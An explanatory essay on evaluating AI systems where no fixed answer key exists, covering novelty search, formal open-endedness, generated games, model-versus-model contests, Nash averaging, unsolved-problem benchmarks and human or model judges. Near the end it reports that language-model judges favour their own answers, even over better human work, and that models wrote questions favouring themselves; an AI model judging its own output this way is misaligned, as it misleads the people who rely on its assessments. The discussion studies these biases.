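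Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 and by 17 points on Epoch's professional work tasks. The game scores match the work results better here than Epoch's general index does, because the two models nearly tie on the index. But GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, which also tests professional work. Between the two versions of Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by almost 8 points while the average on Epoch's work tasks stayed at 65%, though Epoch tested the two versions in separate rounds a month apart.

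Three models are too few to show whether game scores track performance on open-ended work. Two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six, and two of these three are versions of the same model. For six models, the chance is 1 in 720. Epoch graded six models in each round, so running all six on the same games under the same conditions would give a much better comparison.

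## Can evaluation reward novelty instead of a fixed score?

Someone decides in advance what counts as success, whether a model is playing a card game or drafting a report for Epoch AI. An original idea may not fit those requirements. Some researchers argue that aiming directly at a fixed goal can even stop a program from reaching it, so they have tried rewarding novelty instead. Others keep a fixed scoring method but supply an endless stream of new tasks.

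### Searching a maze without aiming for the exit

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the example of a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them free. A score based on how far apart the fingers are would penalise that necessary first step. They call such intermediate steps "stepping stones", and argue that they often look nothing like the goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less guidance a score for closeness to it gives.

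Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm improves the networks by repeatedly copying the best ones with random changes. Normally, the best robots are those that stop nearest the exit. Novelty search works like this instead:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record where it stops.
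2. Find the k nearest places where other robots have stopped, and average the squared distances to them. This average is the robot's novelty.
3. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the stopping place to a permanent archive, so that later robots get little credit for returning there.
4. Copy the most novel robots, with random changes, and repeat.

With k = 2, a robot's novelty is the mean squared distance from where it stops to where its two nearest neighbours stopped. A robot that stops in a dead end, 1 and 2 units from its neighbours, has a novelty of (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. A robot that stops in an unexplored corner, 10 and 12 units from its neighbours, has a novelty of (100 + 144) / 2 = 122. The second robot gets copied, even if the dead end is closer to the exit.

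Lehman and Stanley used two mazes with dead ends near the exit. In the harder one, a robot has to move well away from the exit before it can reach it. They also tried choosing robots at random, and later removed two outer walls from the hard maze:

| Runs that found a solution | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
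| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing at random. In the medium maze, it took three times as many trials as novelty search.

The same approach helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk. Rewarding distance can favour robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is a poor start for walking. With novelty search, once the robots have tried different ways of falling, they have to stay upright to do anything new. In 15 seconds, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those rewarded for distance.

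These experiments support using novelty to find solutions, but not to judge them. Lehman and Stanley still counted a run as successful only if a robot reached the exit. They also used their knowledge of the problem when they defined a robot's behaviour as where it stopped. When they defined behaviour instead as the robot's distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

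### When most novelty is worthless

Removing the walls made novelty search fail because a robot could wander into the empty space outside the maze, where every stopping place was new. If a maze measures 100 × 100 units and the robots can roam over 1,000 × 1,000, 99% of the possible stopping places are outside the maze, so a robot can keep finding new ones without learning anything about corridors.

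Language has far more room for useless novelty. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. Nearly all are gibberish that nobody has written before, so a language model rewarded only for novelty could earn reward indefinitely by producing them.

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search suits problems where something else, such as walls or the laws of physics, limits what a program can do. They suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard, or using novelty search to find a rough solution and an ordinary score to refine it. Both suggestions bring back a fixed requirement. The minimum standard for a maze robot could be staying inside the maze, but one for a research proposal would be much harder to write down.

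### A formal definition of open-endedness

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) try to separate interesting novelty from noise by defining an open-ended system as one that produces outputs a particular observer finds both novel and learnable. The definition applies to a stream of outputs, not to a task.

Suppose the observer has seen the first t outputs and tries to predict output number T. Let error(t, T) be the average size of the mistake. The two conditions are:

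novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with error(t, T′) > error(t, T)

learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, error(t′, T) < error(t, T)

In words, something harder to predict always lies further ahead, and seeing more of the past always makes a given future output easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads another laboratory's papers. Here are some imaginary prediction errors:

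| | Paper 4 | Paper 5 | Paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading 1 paper | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| After reading 2 papers | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| After reading 3 papers | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The rise in error along each row is novelty, and the fall in error down each column is learnability. Physics has followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Someone who knew only Newton's mechanics would have found Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each step helped people understand the next.

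Random noise fails the test. Once you know that a die is fair, its thousandth roll is no harder to predict than its tenth, so the rolls aren't novel. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that shows random noise and occasionally switches to an arbitrary new pattern of noise. Each switch may be a surprise, but earlier patterns don't help anyone predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

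A system that plays only a fixed game can meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, at least for a while, without being able to do open-ended work. They treat the successive versions of AlphaGo during its training as the outputs. Go experts found its moves surprising and improved by studying them, yet later versions could still beat the experts. AlphaGo therefore counted as open-ended to those experts, although it could only play Go.

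### The observer decides

The result of such an evaluation depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect Go strategy, and predicted only how well each version of AlphaGo would do against that strategy, would never find AlphaGo novel. An average player would find it novel but would eventually stop learning from it, because its style would become too strange to follow. The result also depends on the observer's memory. Someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles may find them open-ended until the reader starts forgetting the earlier ones.

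Hughes and colleagues argue that their definition of open-endedness becomes objective once the observer is fixed, because researchers can then measure how well that observer predicts. They suggest asking people, using language models as judges, or training a program to predict the outputs. Before seeing the system, the observer must also choose how to measure mistakes, which determines which features count as interesting. For example, a student who cares about a paper's method but not its font would ignore mistakes in predicting the font.

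But a stream can pass the formal test and still be worthless. Imagine a counter that starts at zero and goes up or down by one after each coin flip. The observer's best prediction is that it will stay where it is, and the average squared error is simply the number of flips still to come:

error(t, T) = T − t

After 10 flips, the error in predicting the counter's position is 10 for flip 20 and 20 for flip 30, so positions further ahead are always harder to predict. After 15 flips, the error for flip 20 has fallen to 5. The counter is therefore both novel and learnable, even though it only adds up coin flips. This means the definition excludes fresh noise but allows noise that accumulates.

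A system can meet the conditions for open-endedness without producing anything useful. Hughes and colleagues warn that even a successful open-ended system might spend its effort on obscure theorems or useless proteins, and that people would need ways to guide it towards useful results. The conditions also don't require a system to explore everything. Systems related to AlphaGo met them without finding the ring attack that later beat KataGo.

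The conditions also apply over an endless future, but any real test has to stop. A system may keep producing surprises for a month and then run out, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to count as open-ended over a limited period.

### Environments that change with the agent

Researchers can keep changing the tasks instead of judging whether outputs are novel. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), a 2019 program, pairs each agent with its own simulated terrain. It makes small random changes to the terrains, searches for new terrains that are challenging and separate good agents from bad ones, and trains each agent on its partner terrain. It also occasionally moves agents to other terrains, in case something learned on one helps on another.

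According to Hughes and colleagues, these transfers let agents eventually solve terrains that they couldn't solve by training on them directly. The easier terrains act as stepping stones, much like the detours in the maze. But POET can vary only certain features of the terrain, so it runs out of new challenges once its agents can handle every combination.

POET also has no common scale. If two laboratories run it, their agents will train on different terrains, and an agent may solve all of its terrains only because they were easy. To compare the agents, someone would have to test both on the same set of terrains, which would be an ordinary benchmark.

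An average score across XLand, DeepMind's collection of 3D worlds containing many different games, could hide complete failures, as it can with Atari. In 2021, DeepMind researchers divided an agent's score on each task by an estimate of what their strongest agents could achieve on it. They then compared agents at several percentiles of these scores, and considered one agent better only if it was at least as good at every percentile and ahead at one or more. Suppose agent A gets 100% on 60 of 100 tasks and zero on the rest, while agent B gets 50% on all of them. A has the higher average, 60% to 50%, but neither counts as better, because A is ahead at the higher percentiles and B at the lower ones.

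The rule leaves many pairs of agents unranked. The scale also depends on DeepMind's own agents, so a score of 100% means matching the best of them, which may be far from perfect play.

A later version, XLand2, has 25 billion possible tasks. An agent called AdA trained on the tasks it was likely to learn most from, and gradually became able to handle a wider range of tasks it had never seen. But even billions of tasks can be variations on a limited set of ideas, and Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty of AdA's abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

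### Games written by a language model

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent and code 1,000 two-player games for $1,162. If the games in their benchmark, gg-bench, leak into training data, researchers can generate new ones. In one game, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its own value to the player's score, while any other number also gives points to the opponent.

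New games have no expert players to test against, so Verma and colleagues trained an opponent for each game by self-play. They saved four versions of it during training and matched them against one another. If one version beat another in more than 80% of their matches, the researchers kept the game and used the losing version as the opponent, because the matches had shown it could be beaten. After this and other checks, 126 games remained.

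However, each pair of versions played only six matches. Two equally good players would split six matches 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time, and four versions make six pairs. Some games may therefore have passed by luck and have an opponent harder to beat than the researchers intended.

Ordinary language models such as GPT-4o won between 7% and 10% of their games, while three reasoning models won between 31% and 36%. The models are now old, and no people took part, so the percentages can't be compared with human ability. But the results show that o1 could write games in which it usually lost to a small program trained only for that game.

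The checks also made the games less varied. Number games rose from 20% of the original set to 37% of the final one, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their rules for winning are harder to program. A process that can generate endless games may therefore keep generating the kinds that are easiest to score.

Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a similar challenge, which it calls the Gardner test after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner. An AI would get the rules of a game in plain English only when play begins, and would fail if it broke any of them. In existing "general game playing" competitions, programs also get the rules only at the start, but in a formal mathematical language.

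### A hundred games from the app charts

*AI GameStore* starts with games that people already enjoy. Its researchers collected 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected games that could be played in a few minutes, had a measurable score and needed little special knowledge. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote simplified versions of the remaining 100 games, and the researchers played them and asked for corrections. Each version took about half an hour to make.

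The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also got two minutes of playing time. The software paused the game every second to give the models time to choose their next actions. Including these pauses, the models took at least 12 times as long as people.

The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root. A single zero would make the whole result zero, so the researchers raised every score below 1% of the human median to 1%. The choice of minimum matters a great deal. Here is an imaginary model that reaches 27% of human level on 65 games and scores zero on the other 35:

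| Lowest score allowed | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 15.0% |

Its ordinary average would be about 18%. The real models had a similar pattern. They made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and usually reached 10% to 30% of human level on the rest. They were clearly worse than people, but 8.5% doesn't describe their play on a typical game.

Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. Newer models are likely to do better, judging by their gains on Earthborne Rangers and ARC-AGI-3.

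### Do all human games add up to general intelligence?

*AI GameStore* argues that people create games partly to prepare for real life, so all possible human games, which it calls the "Multiverse of Human Games", together cover the abilities people need. It concludes that an AI that could learn any of these games as well as a typical person would have human-like general intelligence.

The claim is plausible if "game" is defined broadly enough. People play at negotiating, telling stories and running imaginary countries, and they could turn almost any job into a game. But under that definition, the claim is nearly the same as the claim that an AI which can learn to do anything people do is generally intelligent. Nobody can draw a fair sample from all possible games, either.

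The 100 actual games can be tested, but they are a much weaker basis for the claim. The selection removed games that were long, lacked a measurable score or needed much background knowledge, all of which are common features of real work. It also removed the games most like open-ended tasks. In a role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, a good session is one the players enjoyed, which software can't measure. The researchers acknowledge that the current set covers only casual digital games.

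Even a complete set of games might leave out important abilities, because people design games to be fun. One example is the ability to check 300 invoices for a possible mistake, which is useful partly because people wouldn't do it for fun.

Low scores don't rule out other abilities, since models can write games that they play badly. The results also can't show whether the better players are better at other work, because the top six of the seven models did not differ significantly in the statistical tests.

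### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

New games can keep a benchmark useful, but each game still has a fixed way to win. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, its test of invention, in the first quarter of 2027. Case and Danger describe the test's subject as "open-ended innovation" in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

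The foundation used to say that only humans were capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. The recent proofs of famous conjectures make that claim harder to defend, but the foundation describes them as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through problems once people have stated them formally. In its view, AI still lags behind humans in coming up with ideas and questions.

In September, ARC Prize said it was still exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation. One option would be to hide a known idea from a model and see whether the model rediscovers it. This would give the test an answer key, but a model would get no credit for a better idea that nobody had thought of. Another option would be to measure an invention's effect, as DeepMind did when it counted the multiplications in AlphaTensor's new procedures. This would allow for surprising solutions, but only to problems where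 someone had already decided what to count.

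## What can stand in for an answer key?

When nobody can list the good answers in advance, evaluators need another way to tell better work from worse. They can make systems compete, set problems that nobody has solved, or ask someone to judge the results.

### Contests between models

An answer key stays the same while models get better, but opponents can improve along with them. Google gave this as a reason for launching Kaggle Game Arena, its site where language models play one another. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, report results from three games, using leading models of February 2026:

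- *Chess.* Each pair played 40 games. A model saw the position and earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves, and lost if it failed four times in a row to give a legal one.
- *Poker.* Each pair played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers dealt every sequence of cards twice and had the models swap seats and cards the second time.
- *Werewolf.* Eight players talk and vote. Two are secretly werewolves, who eliminate other players at night, and the rest try to identify them.

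Eight models played all three games. Zero on the chess rating scale is the rating of the weakest player, which is not in the table. The poker figures are winnings per 100 hands, in units of the larger compulsory bet.

| | Chess rating | Poker winnings | Werewolf place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 | 7 |
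| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 | 5 |

For these eight models, the rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker. None reaches the threshold for statistical significance, which is about 0.74. Kelly argues that Werewolf tests the "soft skills" that AI assistants will need, and each game may well test something useful. But someone who wanted a single measure of strategic ability would get a different winner depending on the game.

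The poker ranking also depended heavily on one weak player. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of all the losses. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three opponents, but it won so much from them that it finished third of ten on winnings. GPT-5 mini finished last but still won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. It opened the betting with 98% of its hands, and Gemini 3 Pro folded unusually often, so GPT-5 mini may have won many hands simply by betting.

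Google also had an interest in the results, since it owns Kaggle and makes the Gemini models. The researchers balanced the Werewolf rules using games in which Gemini 3 Pro controlled all eight players, so the rules may suit its style. They published the software and the records of the games, which lets outsiders check for this.

Ratings like these compare the models only with one another, so fixed opponents provide a more stable scale. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft against programs written by people. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score but won only 7% of its games against three of the strongest human-written programs. If a later model wins 30% against the same three, it will have written a better program, regardless of how other models perform. Like any other test, this one will be saturated once models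 beat those programs every time.

### Models that set questions for one another

Models can also provide the tasks. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had six language models play 50 rounds of the following contest:

1. Each model writes a short program and asks what it will output. Software runs the program to find the right answer, and the model supplies nine wrong ones.
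2. Software rejects questions that are too similar to the same model's earlier ones.
3. Every model answers all the questions, including its own, as multiple choice. It answers each one several times, with different options in a different order.
4. The researchers compare each pair of models and update their ratings with TrueSkill, a system like Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

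Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead. In another experiment, four weaker models wrote the questions, and their questions were enough to separate Sonnet 4 from Sonnet 3.5. The ranking stayed much the same when the two stronger models also wrote questions. This is encouraging for anyone testing a model more capable than the testers. But it worked because a weak model can write a program whose output it can't predict and a computer can run the program to find the answer, whereas nobody can run a research proposal to find out how good it is.

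Gould and colleagues also found that models could write questions that favoured themselves. Part of this result comes from looking only at questions that the model that wrote them had usually answered correctly, which guarantees that model a high score. Suppose every model gets a random half of all questions right, whoever wrote them. On the questions that a model both wrote and got right, it would score 100% and its rivals about 50%, even if it had no skill at favouring itself.

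The task is narrow, and a model that can run code could answer every question. The six models, from 2024 and 2025, may also share blind spots that their questions would miss.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Four of the six SKATE players were Claude models. If they shared weaknesses, a rival that exploited them would gain against all four, so a ranking can depend on which models the organisers include.

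Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues studied this problem in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), using cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. Each has an average win rate of 50%, and Elo gives them equal ratings. Elo therefore predicts an even match between any two, although one of them wins 90% of the time.

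Now suppose someone enters an exact copy of A. No model has become better or worse, but the averages change. C now has two opponents it usually beats, so its average rises to (90 + 90 + 10) / 3, or 63%. B has two it usually loses to, so its average falls to 37%. Elo ratings fitted to these results would put C about 144 points above B and predict that C beats B 70% of the time, when C actually loses to B 90% of the time.

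Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a method called Nash averaging to prevent this. Imagine that two people each secretly choose a model, and the two models play. Someone who always chose A would lose to an opponent who chose C. The only strategy that no opponent can beat on average is to choose A, B and C at random, a third of the time each. This is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which neither person can do better by changing strategy alone. Nash averaging uses these probabilities to weight the opponents:

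Nash score of a model = sum of (opponent's weight × win rate against that opponent)

The sum includes the model's score against itself, which is 50%. When the copy is added, the two versions of A split A's weight of 1/3 evenly, so each gets 1/6. Other splits would also be unbeatable, but the method uses the most even one. B's score is then 1/6 × 10% + 1/6 × 10% + 1/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 90%, which is still 50%.

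| | Average win rate, three models | Average win rate with a copy of A | Nash score, with or without the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of A | – | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 37% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 63% | 50% |

(Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of winning instead of the win rate, but the weights in this example are the same.)

Such cycles occur in practice. In data that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings favoured the wrong player in two of those three pairings.

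The method can also weight tasks by having one imaginary person choose among programs while another chooses the games on which those programs will do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 players on 54 Atari games and found that a human tied with the best programs, although the programs had far higher scores on many games. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs. By definition, every player with a positive weight in the equilibrium ties for first place, so the tie is less striking than it sounds.

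*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that weighting tasks this way can leave some of them out of the score and gives users no way to say that a task matters more to them. A hospital, for example, may care most about a task on which the leading models hardly differ. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reasons to reject the weights, and that a slight difference in the results can change the weights abruptly.

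### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no answer to leak, and a solution is valuable in itself. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems contains 50 problems that professional mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Mantell and Stewart reported that AI had solved three of them by 31 July 2026, and that its best mathematics had so far applied known techniques. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, hopes that many of the problems will require new ones. Both the count and the assessment of AI's mathematics predate Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

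So few successes make it hard to compare models. Suppose two equally good models solve four problems between them, with no overlap. The split will be 3–1 or 4–0 in 62.5% of cases, so a model with three solutions may be no better than a model with one. The result also depends on how many attempts each company paid for. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it from their training data, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions.

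A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems listed on a website that Bloom runs. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but it showed skill at searching the literature rather than at solving open problems.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers more subjects, with 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange websites on topics from mathematics to history and science fiction. Language models screen each answer for errors, and people can then check the answers that pass. When UQ launched in August 2025, the best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions. The screening can accept wrong answers, so this pass rate does not measure accuracy. People had confirmed that some of the answers were correct.

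FrontierMath and UQ make different compromises between how reliably answers can be checked and how many subjects are covered. Mathematicians can agree that a proof is right even if nobody expected it, but a benchmark limited to such problems favours mathematics and computing. A historian's new explanation for the fall of an empire may be excellent, yet no check will settle whether it is correct. Evaluators hope to avoid relying on judgement, but they need it to grade questions like that.

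### Judging a waterfall

Some tasks are easy for people to judge but very hard for software to score. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) used four tasks in the building game Minecraft: find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall, build a pen for animals, and build a house that matches its village. The organisers gave contestants a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. A person watched videos of two agents and chose the one that had done the task better. The TrueSkill rating system then turned these choices into ratings.

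*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that judges in the 2022 contest rated human players well above the best agents. A points system might have hidden this gap. If a developer gave points for falling water, for example, an agent might learn to empty its bucket off the nearest ledge, whereas a person can see at once that the result is ugly. But judges have to watch new videos for each new agent, and their tastes may differ.

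Preference arenas such as Arena, formerly LMArena, apply the same idea to chatbots. Visitors submit their own requests and vote between anonymous answers, and the site can collect huge numbers of votes because it doesn't pay them. However, visitors often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and may prefer one that is longer or more flattering. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also showed that companies have been able to test many versions and publish the best rating.

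The mix of requests also affects the ranking. Suppose 90% of requests are casual and 10% are about research, and a model wins 55% of votes on the casual ones but only 20% on research. It wins 51.5% of votes overall and ranks above a rival that is far better at research. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* shows that Elo-style ratings are sensitive to this kind of repetition in the data. It proposes a relative of Nash averaging, which Game Arena used for its Werewolf ratings.

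Experts can make their standards more explicit by writing a rubric. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 262 doctors helped write criteria, each worth positive or negative points, for replies in 5,000 health conversations. Suppose a reply to someone with chest pain can earn 10 points for urging emergency care and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 8 for suggesting a harmful medicine. A reply that only urges emergency care scores 10/15, or 67%. If it also suggests the medicine, it scores 2/15, or 13%. A language model checks the replies against the criteria, which makes marking cheap. However, a reply gets no credit for a good idea that the doctors didn't anticipate.

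### How reliable are the judges?

When judging ordinary chatbot answers, language models can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 matched people's choices 85% of the time, while people matched each other's 81% of the time.

Research ideas are harder to judge. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best model was only about two standard deviations above chance. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

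An unreliable judge can still compare two systems if its mistakes are random and it sees enough examples. Suppose system X's proposals are better than system Y's in 70% of pairs. A judge who is right 77% of the time will prefer X in about 61% of pairs, and about 80 pairs would normally be enough to show that X is ahead. A judge who is right 60% of the time will prefer X in only 54% of pairs, so the evaluator would need about 600.

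More examples don't help if the judge is biased. Zheng and colleagues found signs that GPT-4 and an early Claude model favoured their own answers, although GPT-3.5 did not. The study had too little data to settle the question. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to recognise their own writing and found that models that recognised it better also favoured it more (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024). The models in both studies are old, but Epoch AI's recent study of real work found that current models still prefer their own output to better work by people.

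### Choosing a substitute

| | Contests | Unsolved problems | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Each game is cheap, but a ranking may need thousands | Attempts are expensive, and experts have to choose the problems | Experts are expensive, models are cheap |
| Repeatability | Good with the same opponents and software | Poor, because a published solution spoils the problem | Fair, but judges disagree |
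| Resistance to gaming | Hard to memorise, but developers can train for the game | Strong where a proof can be checked | Weak, because developers can learn what judges like |
| Closeness to real use | Usually low | High for some kinds of research | High when experts judge real work |

Evaluators can shorten contests by skipping games whose results are already clear. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a scheduler that gives more games to closely matched pairs, which saved about 62% of the games across a set of ten. This reduces the number of games needed but doesn't make the contests more like real use.

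Judgement can come closest to real use, but the cheapest judges are also the least trustworthy. As a compromise, evaluators can have a model judge everything and experts judge a random sample. Suppose the model picks system X in 60% of 1,000 pairs. Experts judge a random 100 of those pairs and pick X in 52, whereas the model picked X in 60 of the same 100. The model appears to overrate X by 8 points, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 pairs is 52%. This correction is uncertain because it rests on only 100 pairs, and evaluators would need a new sample once developers started training their systems to score well with the model.
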